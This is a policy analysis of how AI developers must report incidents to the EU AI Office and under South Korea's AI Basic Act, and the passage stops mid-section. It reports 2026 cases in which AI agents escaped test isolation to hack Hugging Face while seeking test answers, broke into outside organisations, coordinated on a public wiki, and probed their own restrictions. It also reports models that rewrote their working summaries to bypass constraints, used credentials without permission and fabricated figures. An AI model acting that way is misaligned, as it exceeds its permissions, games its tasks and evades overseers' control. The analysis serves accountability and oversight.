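Providers send serious incident reports to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to national authorities. Article 55(3) of the AI Act extends the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to whatever providers submit under Article 55, including trade secrets. Commitment 9 does not require reports, or even summaries of them, to be published.

The public may therefore learn little except that a report exists. Regnier declined to say when the Commission had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Without that date and the date OpenAI learned of its models' involvement, outsiders can't tell whether the company met its deadline.

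Confidentiality also has advantages. A report on stolen weights may describe security flaws that the provider has not yet fixed, and providers would write less candid root cause analyses if they expected them to be published. But other developers with the same flaws, and organisations that the thief might attack, learn of the danger only if the provider or the authorities choose to warn them.

### What binds a provider that did not sign

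Providers that did not sign the Code can use other appropriate methods to show that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A non-signatory such as Meta must still report serious incidents, but its only time limit is "without undue delay".

Nobody has yet settled how many days that is. If a provider that hadn't signed the Code took three weeks to report a death, the Commission could argue that signatories have only ten days, which shows what a careful company can manage. The provider could answer that it never agreed to the Code and needed the time to investigate. The Code's deadlines would be relevant evidence in such a dispute, but not conclusive.

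The looser time limit matters less if the AI Office can learn of incidents in other ways. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and other information from any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it has signed the Code. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the AI Office sent its first such requests on 29 August 2026. One set concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. But these powers work best when officials already have some idea of what to ask.

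Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool through which engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can contact the AI Office anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another company's model can lodge a complaint if they suspect that the model's provider has broken its obligations. The general complaints tool is open to any member of the public but does not cover those obligations, so a user who suspects that a provider has not reported an incident would have to find another way to raise it.

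### The fine for failing to report

Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

Press reports often cite a higher maximum fine. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for example, gives €35 million or 7% of turnover. That is the highest fine in the Act, and it applies to violations such as using prohibited AI systems. The Commission could not impose it on a model provider for failing to report a serious incident.

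The Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently, so missing one of the Code's deadlines is not enough by itself. A signatory that reports a theft of model weights on the eighth day instead of the fifth has broken its commitment, but to fine it, the Commission would still have to show that the theft was a serious incident under the Act and that the three extra days were an undue delay.

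Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine.

### Model Reports as a second channel

Under Commitment 9, the AI Office learns little about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Commitment 7 of the Code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report for each model by the time they place it on the market. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The AI Office therefore receives it even if nothing has gone wrong.

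In the earlier example of a model that breaks into a replica of a hospital's network during a test, the provider has no serious incident to report. But it must include the result in its Model Report, because the AI Office requires signatories to include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. Signatories must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets officials judge for themselves what happened. They may redact the report only if national security law requires it.

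The drawback is that the test may take place months before the release, and the signatory need not tell the AI Office about it in the meantime. A signatory can also submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. It then has to provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the detailed test results, so the AI Office might receive them three weeks after the model's release.

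#### When a risk assessment no longer holds

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. To make this easier to check, it must list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a provider that argues its model is safe to release because the model can't complete a cyberattack without expert help must revise the report if a later test shows that it can.

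Near misses can be grounds for updating a Model Report, but it is less clear whether every near miss requires an update. In the Code's section on safety frameworks, near misses count only if they are likely to indicate that the risks are unacceptable. The list for Model Reports has no such condition, which favours reading it to include every near miss. A provider could reply that the general test still applies, and that a trivial near miss doesn't meet it because it doesn't undermine anything.

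The near miss can also involve "a similar model", including one from another company. If one provider announces that its agents nearly disabled a power grid, a competitor with a comparable model may have to reconsider its own report. But the competitor would need to hear about the event, and the Code does not require the first provider to tell it.

Updates take longer than incident reports because the provider must first carry out a full risk assessment and only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". Once it has approved the new version internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. The theft in the stolen-weights example would almost certainly require an update. If the provider approved that update on Monday 12 April, it would have to give the AI Office access by 19 April, more than six weeks after the initial incident report.

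For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. But it can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, so these updates won't necessarily include near misses that the signatory decided not to report earlier.

The AI Office can also learn of near misses from the monitoring patterns in a serious incident report, a route Hennis does not count among his three measures. A provider that reports a successful attack on a hospital might have to add that its agents had tried and failed to attack twenty others. That information could help officials judge how common the problem is, but they would receive it only after an attack had succeeded.

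#### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Signatories also send the AI Office their Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risks across their models. For each risk they rank in tiers of severity, they must estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

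Such a forecast could warn officials of a dangerous capability before any model has it. It is also the least reliable of these sources, because signatories may give a range of dates or a probability, and a company that expects such a capability soon has a commercial reason to be vague. A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to give the AI Office this forecast or a Model Report, so officials who want comparable information have to ask for it.

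## Which incidents of 2026 were reported to the EU

Between April and July 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside computer systems, or used them without permission, in at least five cases that later became public. OpenAI notified the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic told officials about its own case before announcing it. OpenAI filed no formal report about the incident involving the software registry RubyGems, and probably none about the one involving the German site DseWiki. It is unclear whether Google told the Commission anything.

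### The five cases

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure the limits of their ability. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The models were looking for the answers to the test.

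Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery to 20 July, so OpenAI went public within about a day.

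Anthropic searched the records of more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face attack, and identified three incidents in which Claude models had accessed the live systems of outside organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic announced its findings on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April, so the public heard about the earliest of them at least three months afterwards.

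OpenAI's agents had meanwhile taken over DseWiki, a site for German software developers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From 11 May to 2 July, the agents used the site to store results, share answers and leave tips for later agents. Some also looked for ways around their own restrictions and tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history and, as ABC Color reports, counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

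The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. That wording suggests the company already knew about the episode, but it does not show when the company found out.

On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagree about whether an attack took place, which affects whether OpenAI had anything to report.

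Google's model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it in May. Google confirmed this in September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. They put the delay at nearly two months. If they are counting from the day Google found out, Google learned of the break-ins in about July.

The last column of the table below shows the time from the start of each event to the day the public learned whose models were involved. A blank cell means the information is unknown.

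| Case | When it happened | Developer found out | Commission told | Public learned | Who brought it to light | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 9 July | 20 July | By 23 July | 21 July (the breach itself: 16 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | | Before 30 July, in a briefing | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 months or more |
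| OpenAI, DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | | No report by 18 September, according to Euractiv | 4 September | Outside researchers | 116 days |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September | Outside researchers | More than 3 months |
| Google, three companies | May | About July (inferred) | | September | *The Wall Street Journal* | 3 months or more |

The public learned fastest about the Hugging Face attack, the case in which the victim noticed the intrusion. DseWiki had hardly any active editors left to notice one. GovAI observes that the public has heard of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require companies to report. The table includes only incidents that somebody found, so the true delays may be longer and the number of cases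 higher.

OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on an outside website in May, two months before they again communicated through unauthorised channels during the Hugging Face attack. A report in May or June would have shown officials this behaviour before the more serious incident. But OpenAI could have sent one only if it knew at the time what its agents were doing.

### Which incident OpenAI reported

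Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about DseWiki. On 7 September, three days after the researchers published, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident". He then confirmed that it had received "an incident report" from OpenAI and was examining it. ABC Color and Hennis both presented this as a report about the wiki, and Hennis used it to argue that OpenAI had reported something it might not have been required to report. But according to Euractiv, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, not DseWiki.

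Regnier did not say which incident the report concerned. He had been speaking about DseWiki, so listeners could reasonably assume the report was about that incident, but he may have meant the one about the Hugging Face attack. On 23 July he had already confirmed a "notification" from OpenAI about that attack, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He declined to say when the report he mentioned in September had arrived, though the date would have shown which incident it concerned.

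Regnier more likely meant the Hugging Face incident than the DseWiki one. Euractiv distinguishes between the three OpenAI incidents, and it published its article eleven days after he spoke. If he had meant DseWiki, the Commission would already have had a report on it by then. However, the article does not attribute its statement about DseWiki to an official, and OpenAI could have filed a report later.

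If OpenAI did not report DseWiki, it did not show the caution that Hennis explains. The evidence would then support Euractiv's inference that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. Euractiv notes that the Hugging Face incident seems to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents.

The evidence on RubyGems is firmer, because a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It is less clear whether the Commission thinks OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv writes that EU rules required a report, but adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

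### Informal briefings and formal reports

On 31 July, senior officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" of the incidents before they became public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. The companies were going to send more information, and the officials had not yet decided whether to follow up "more formally".

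In OpenAI's case, "public" presumably refers to its announcement of 21 July, since Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days earlier. If so, OpenAI told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, almost as soon as it knew. That would be well within the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, provided that OpenAI sent a report with the required contents. Regnier called the submission a notification and gave no details.

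A briefing can reach officials sooner than a report because it doesn't require a form. But a report under the Code gives them a written account of the chain of events and the company's countermeasures, and it starts a schedule of updates. Officials who have only been briefed by phone must remember to ask for these details and updates, and may later find it hard to show what the company told them.

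Anthropic has probably filed formal reports as well. On 9 November, journalists in Lisbon asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office. She said yes, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She did not say which incidents or when, so her answer does not show that Anthropic filed a separate report on each of its three break-ins.

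All five cases began before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the reporting duty, including through fines. During the duty's first year, the AI Office could only help companies comply and receive information from them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

When OpenAI's agents were active on DseWiki and RubyGems, a provider therefore could not yet be fined for failing to report an incident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the Hugging Face attack came days before the power to fine took effect. It told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". The Commission might argue that a company that had not reported a serious incident by 2 August was still breaking the law after that date. The company could reply that its failure to report belonged to the period before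 then, but nobody has tested either argument.

### How the AI Office responded

The AI Office's first formal step was to send providers general questions. On 1 September, Regnier confirmed that these requests for information had gone to more than 30 providers, ABC Color reports, but the Commission did not name them. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

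Virkkunen described these requests in October. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked about testing by outside experts, monitoring how people use the models, and security, including whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. These questions concern general precautions, so a company could answer all of them without mentioning a particular incident.

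In early September, the Commission also publicly warned the industry to take incident reporting seriously, when Regnier said that reports were "not just a tick-box". Later that month, the Commission was discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other leading developers, a spokesperson told Euractiv.

#### The inquiry reported in October

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Constantin's summary in The Next Web. The Next Web had not independently verified the Euronews report.

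Hardwareluxx noted on 15 October that the Commission was only asking for information and had found no infringement, so the word "investigating" could suggest more than the Commission had done. The Act allows the Commission to make either a simple request or a request by formal decision, and it was not publicly known which the companies had received.

Formal proceedings are a further step and may end in a fine, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. A Commission regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how they open and close, and how a provider can see the file and respond to preliminary findings. In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said that the first measures were always requests for information, but that the Commission could also open investigations. She probably would not have put it that way if the Commission had already opened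 one, so the inquiry that Euronews reported was most likely still at the information-gathering stage.

Fischer and Presta, citing Euronews, write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. The two accounts of the Euronews report, by Constantin and Hardwareluxx, refer to voluntary information from both companies. The AI Office may well have wanted more than OpenAI's incident report contained, but the available accounts do not show that it judged the report itself inadequate.

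#### The questions of November

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* gives the fullest account. The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

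By then all the companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing their replies. Virkkunen said officials had received incident reports but still did not have a complete picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that other companies had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

More than three months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission still had to ask two of the largest developers how many incidents they had had. This is unusually direct evidence of how well the reporting duty works. One reason the Commission had to ask is that the law requires reports only on serious incidents, although Virkkunen told the journalists that companies must always report an incident. Another reason is that companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Better monitoring inside the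 companies would help with this, but heavier fines would do little.

The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argued that the AI Office should therefore concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models.

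The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, so how much officials learn from a report depends largely on the company that wrote it. OpenAI chose to let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. GovAI writes that limited, voluntary investigations like this identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

### Routes that do not depend on the developer

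The AI Office can also learn of an incident from a whistleblower, its own scientific advisers or a company that builds on the model. None needs the developer's consent to report, but each has limits that would have mattered in the five cases.

#### Whistleblowers

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is best suited to incidents that a company has not disclosed. It accepts anonymous reports from contractors as well as employees, according to Help Net Security, so someone at the laboratory that tested Gemini could probably have used it to report the three break-ins.

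Employees of AI companies do seem willing to speak out. By mid-September, several current and former employees had publicly raised safety concerns. But whistleblowers can only report incidents they know about, and an engineer who has never seen an agent's logs knows no more than the company's management. The whistleblower tool helps most when staff have found an incident and managers have decided not to report it.

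#### Companies that build on the model

A company that builds on another provider's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the AI Act if it suspects that the provider has failed to report an incident. The company must explain why it qualifies to complain, give its reasons and email a signed form to the AI Office. It cannot complain anonymously, so it must be willing to accuse a supplier its own product depends on.

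Most of the people who found or were affected by the incidents of 2026 cannot use this route. RubyGems could complain about OpenAI only if it also built an AI system on one of OpenAI's models. Uncovering the DseWiki and RubyGems cases did not in itself entitle the researchers to complain, and the general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of model providers. The researchers could still write to the AI Office informally, and in practice publication was enough to get the Commission's attention.

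#### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel, which advises on enforcing the Act. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority must approve the alert, which has to name a contact at the provider and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

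An alert allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model and ask the provider to take measures. The panel can also issue an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then place the model in that class, and the provider would have to report serious incidents. This could help when the provider of a dangerous model denies that it belongs in the class.

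The alert is the EU route closest to a danger trigger, because the experts can act on a suspected risk before anyone has been harmed. But they have difficulty getting evidence. Most of them work in universities, and panel membership does not give them access to a company's unreleased models or logs. If a third of the members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse. An expert who wants to know whether an unreleased model has escaped from a test therefore depends on published research, the provider or what officials pass on.

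The Commission did consult the panel about the summer's events. Its page on the panel reports a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The agenda also covered how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The page does not mention an alert. Panel member Maarten Herbosch co-wrote the Lawfare article arguing that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable.

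### OpenAI's own reporting framework

OpenAI responded to the criticism with a voluntary system for disclosing misalignment to the public. It had promised one when it acknowledged the DseWiki episode, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on its models' behaviour. The framework defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. Behaviour can qualify without harming anyone, so the framework covers near misses and early warning signs for which the AI Act does not require a separate report.

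Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and they place the case in one of three tracks:

- A case that is ready for disclosure should appear within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation should appear within 12 business days.
- A complex case, especially one involving third parties, goes into a slower track with no fixed timetable.

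A published report describes what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it intends to do about it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises the first six. In one, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. In another, a model found access credentials online, used them without permission, and then made up the figures it still could not obtain. Two more resemble the summer's cases: agents used a software repository as a message board, and agents shared files on a public website although their instructions allowed only local files.

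None of the six cases would clearly count as a serious incident under the AI Act. But if a model rewrites its own instructions, a government would want to know before such a model does any damage. Information about this behavior is now public, so officials in Brussels can read about it.

The system's main weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish. Staff can flag a case, but senior safety and alignment leaders decide what happens to it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. It also warns that the six reports do not indicate how often its models misbehave, so an official could use them to learn what kinds of problems exist, but not whether those problems are becoming more common.

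The framework's deadlines are also loosest for the most serious cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the slow track. The public might therefore learn within days that a model had hidden a small mistake, but wait indefinitely to learn that agents had broken into another company. The Code instead sets shorter deadlines for more serious incidents, and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office.

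A case outside Europe shows how a long investigation can delay a warning. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of completing its internal investigation first. The new framework provides for notifying affected third parties and for publishing before OpenAI has fixed a problem, but it sets no deadline for warning the victim of a complex incident or the victim's government.

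## What South Korea requires developers to monitor and submit

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of high-compute systems to manage the systems' risks, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry, MSIT. In August 2026, the required submission was still a file about the company's risk management, and no binding rule required developers to report each incident. MSIT had drafted such a rule, with a first report due within 24 hours, but it is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted it.

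### The duties in Article 32

The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life. This includes development and training, according to the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft (BSA, 2026). If a model can write working cyberattacks, for example, the developer would have to discover that ability, judge how much damage an attacker could do with it, and add safeguards.

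The developer must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the minister.

The government introduced these duties to prevent serious harm to society if a highly advanced AI system escapes human control, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. But a company can monitor incidents without reporting them, so how much the ministry learns depends on what the company has to submit.

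It is less clear how the duties apply to unreleased models. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes an AI developer under the Act as someone who "develops and provides" AI. A company that already offers one model in South Korea meets that description, and the reference to the whole life of a system suggests that the company must manage the risks of its next model during training. A company that has never offered anything in the country could argue that the Act does not yet apply to it.

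### What "results" means

Shin & Kim say the submission covers the results of identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and the establishment of the risk management system. Kim (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, likewise writes that companies build the system and then submit the results of doing so. Both descriptions fit a compliance file, which officials can read to see what precautions a company has taken. An incident might appear in the file if it revealed a new risk, but neither account mentions a separate report for each incident or a deadline for the file.

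Article 32(3) leaves the details of how to comply with the article to a ministerial notice, which would be binding. South Korea had apparently not issued one by 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. BSA's comments of that date list only the Act, its Enforcement Decree and non-binding guidelines as existing rules on Article 32.

MSIT has drafted one at least twice. It published the first draft on 8 September 2025, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Under that draft, a company would have had to submit its results within three months of confirmation (presumably that the rules covered its system), within one month of a material change or a new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. After that, it would have had to submit results every year.

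The one-month deadline matters most for early warning because it applies to new risks even if no harm has occurred. If a developer found on 10 June that its model could disable a power grid, it would have to tell MSIT by 10 July.

MSIT proposed a faster and more detailed procedure for incidents in its 2026 draft. BSA objects to that procedure at length but does not mention a timetable for the compliance file, so its comments do not show whether the draft keeps the one-month deadline for new risks.

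| | Act and Decree | Draft notice of 2025 | Draft notice of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 22 January 2026 | Draft | Draft in August 2026 |
| File of results | Required, with no known deadline | Within three months, then yearly | BSA does not say |
| New risk without an incident | No known deadline | Within one month | BSA does not say |
| First report of an incident | No separate duty | Within seven days | Within 24 hours |

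"Results" would therefore cover both a file and incident reports if MSIT adopted either draft. The guidelines that accompanied the 2025 draft include forms, according to Baker Botts, but guidelines cannot oblige a company to submit them.

### What would count as a safety incident

Under the 2026 draft, which BSA quotes, an "AI-related safety incident" occurs when a malfunction "or a similar cause" leads either to a risk that is "actually realized" or to serious harm to public safety. The draft defines risk by how likely an infringement of someone's life, body or fundamental rights is and how severe the harm could be.

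Only the second version requires the harm to be serious. Read literally, the first would cover even a minor infringement of a fundamental right. South Korea's constitution protects many such rights, which BSA says include equality, privacy, property, free expression and the choice of occupation. An AI agent that broke into a company's servers might infringe privacy or property rights even if it did no lasting damage. The EU's definition has a similar problem. The European Commission tried to solve it in its draft guidance by limiting reports to large-scale infringements, and MSIT could do the same.

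BSA says the draft clearly sets a high threshold for severity, but also warns that companies might have to report minor problems such as inaccurate answers. The second reading is closer to the wording of the definition. BSA proposes listing specific harms instead, such as death, serious injury and major property damage. That would make the duty easier to follow, but it would exclude a break-in that hurt nobody and cost little.

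BSA also argues that a broad definition could lead companies to assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. The draft does not entirely support this argument, because its definition of risk does not depend on which risks the company chose to assess. A company that had not looked for a risk would still have to report it once it led to harm, though it would be less likely to notice it.

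Two kinds of event probably fall outside the definition:

- **Misuse.** If a criminal asks a model to write an attack and the model complies, nothing has malfunctioned. MSIT would have to treat the misuse as "a similar cause".
- **Near misses.** The Korean wording in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026) can be translated as a risk that "actually arises". Since the draft defines risk as a likelihood, one could argue that a near miss is enough. But the final report must state the scale of the harm, which suggests that MSIT has actual harm in mind.

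The incident procedure in the 2026 draft is therefore mostly triggered by harm, like the EU's. If a model breaks into a replica of a hospital's network during a test, the developer has no incident to report, but the result would still belong in its compliance file as an identified risk.

### The three incident reports

Under the 2026 draft, a company would report an incident to MSIT within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Within seven days of that first report, it would describe its initial response. Within 15 days of the first report, it would send a final report on the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and its plan to prevent a recurrence.

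Suppose a developer learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 and files each report at the last moment. The first is due by 9 a.m. on 2 March, the second on 9 March and the third on 17 March. If the incident were a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have until 6 March to send its first report to the AI Office.

The Korean draft's 24-hour deadline would apply to every reportable incident, which makes it stricter than both the Code's deadlines for frontier models and California's rules. California also has a 24-hour deadline, but only for the most urgent cases. BSA calls the Korean deadline out of step with the EU and California, but for the EU it cites the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which run from two to 15 days, and the Code's deadlines are a closer comparison.

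BSA's objection to the 15-day deadline for the final report is stronger. Engineers may need more than 15 days to find out why a model misbehaved, and the EU's Code allows 60 days after the company resolves the incident. MSIT could extend this deadline without losing much early warning, since officials would already have the first two reports.

The draft also leaves unclear when a company becomes "aware" of an incident. It could be when an engineer first suspects one, when the company reasonably believes one has happened, or when the company has confirmed it. BSA wants the reporting period to start only at confirmation. That would spare companies from reporting false alarms, but a company could then investigate for weeks before the 24 hours began. OpenAI did something similar before it told Australia's government about the Medicare breach.

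When an incident happens in another company's product that uses the model, the draft also does not say whether the model's developer or the company running the product must report it. BSA points out that a developer may not know what happened unless its customer says so. MSIT could require the customer to tell the developer, or require both to report to the ministry.

### Which systems the duty covers

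The Enforcement Decree sets three criteria for Article 32, and a system must meet all of them:

1. The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP in total to train it.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a widespread and significant impact on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

BSA lists the same three criteria but later writes that any system above the compute threshold is covered. Kim states, in a description published in November 2026, that all three must apply. According to Kim, the government considers compute, technical level and the likely extent of harm together, instead of only what people use the system for.

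A company could use the second and third criteria to deny that it has any duty. Neither sets a numerical threshold, and a developer could claim that its safeguards make a widespread impact unlikely. A provider could argue something similar under the EU's rules, but there the compute threshold creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut.

#### Whether any model qualifies

MSIT said in September 2025 that no model met the standard. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government repeated this when the Act took effect, saying that no model in the world met the standard. *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*, a report by the broadcaster SBS on a ministry briefing, said more cautiously that there was "virtually" no such model in South Korea or abroad.

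These statements are hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used to train AI models, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4. Such estimates are uncertain, but Epoch's would have to be more than four times too high for either model to fall below the threshold.

MSIT may have meant that no model met all three criteria. It would be hard to argue that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, did not use the most advanced technology, so MSIT would have to believe that the model could not have a widespread impact. Or MSIT may count only compute figures that developers have confirmed, which would let a developer stay outside the rules by keeping its figure secret.

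The claim is even harder to defend for late 2026, because developers have since released much more capable models and probably used more compute for the largest. But neither Kim nor BSA names a model that MSIT treats as covered. BSA's detailed objections suggest that at least some of its members expect the duty to apply to them.

#### Who works out the compute

The developer makes the first calculation because only it has the full training records. In its 2025 draft guidelines, MSIT offered three ways to do this, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs.

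A common theoretical estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold. For the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, developers have to count only the active ones.

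The developer can calculate training compute from hardware logs by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 100,000 chips each perform 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days. An outsider who knows the size of a company's data centre can make a rough estimate, but has to guess how long the training run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked.

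The 2026 draft counts all computation related to training, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and data preparation. Companies may leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the system's capabilities. A failed training run might qualify, but BSA complains that the draft does not define the phrase. A developer close to the threshold would have a reason to interpret it broadly and exclude more computation.

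The draft would also cover a company that turns another developer's model into a high-compute system through a "substantial modification", another undefined term. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 2 × 10^25 in further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the customer takes on all the duties in Article 32 and the original developer has none. BSA objects that the customer cannot assess risks from the original training because it has never seen the training data or the test results. BSA proposes limiting the customer's duty to risks that the modification created.

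That would be fairer to the customer, but then nobody would have to report on risks from the original training. The case is probably rare, since few customers can afford that much further training.

### How the duty reaches foreign developers

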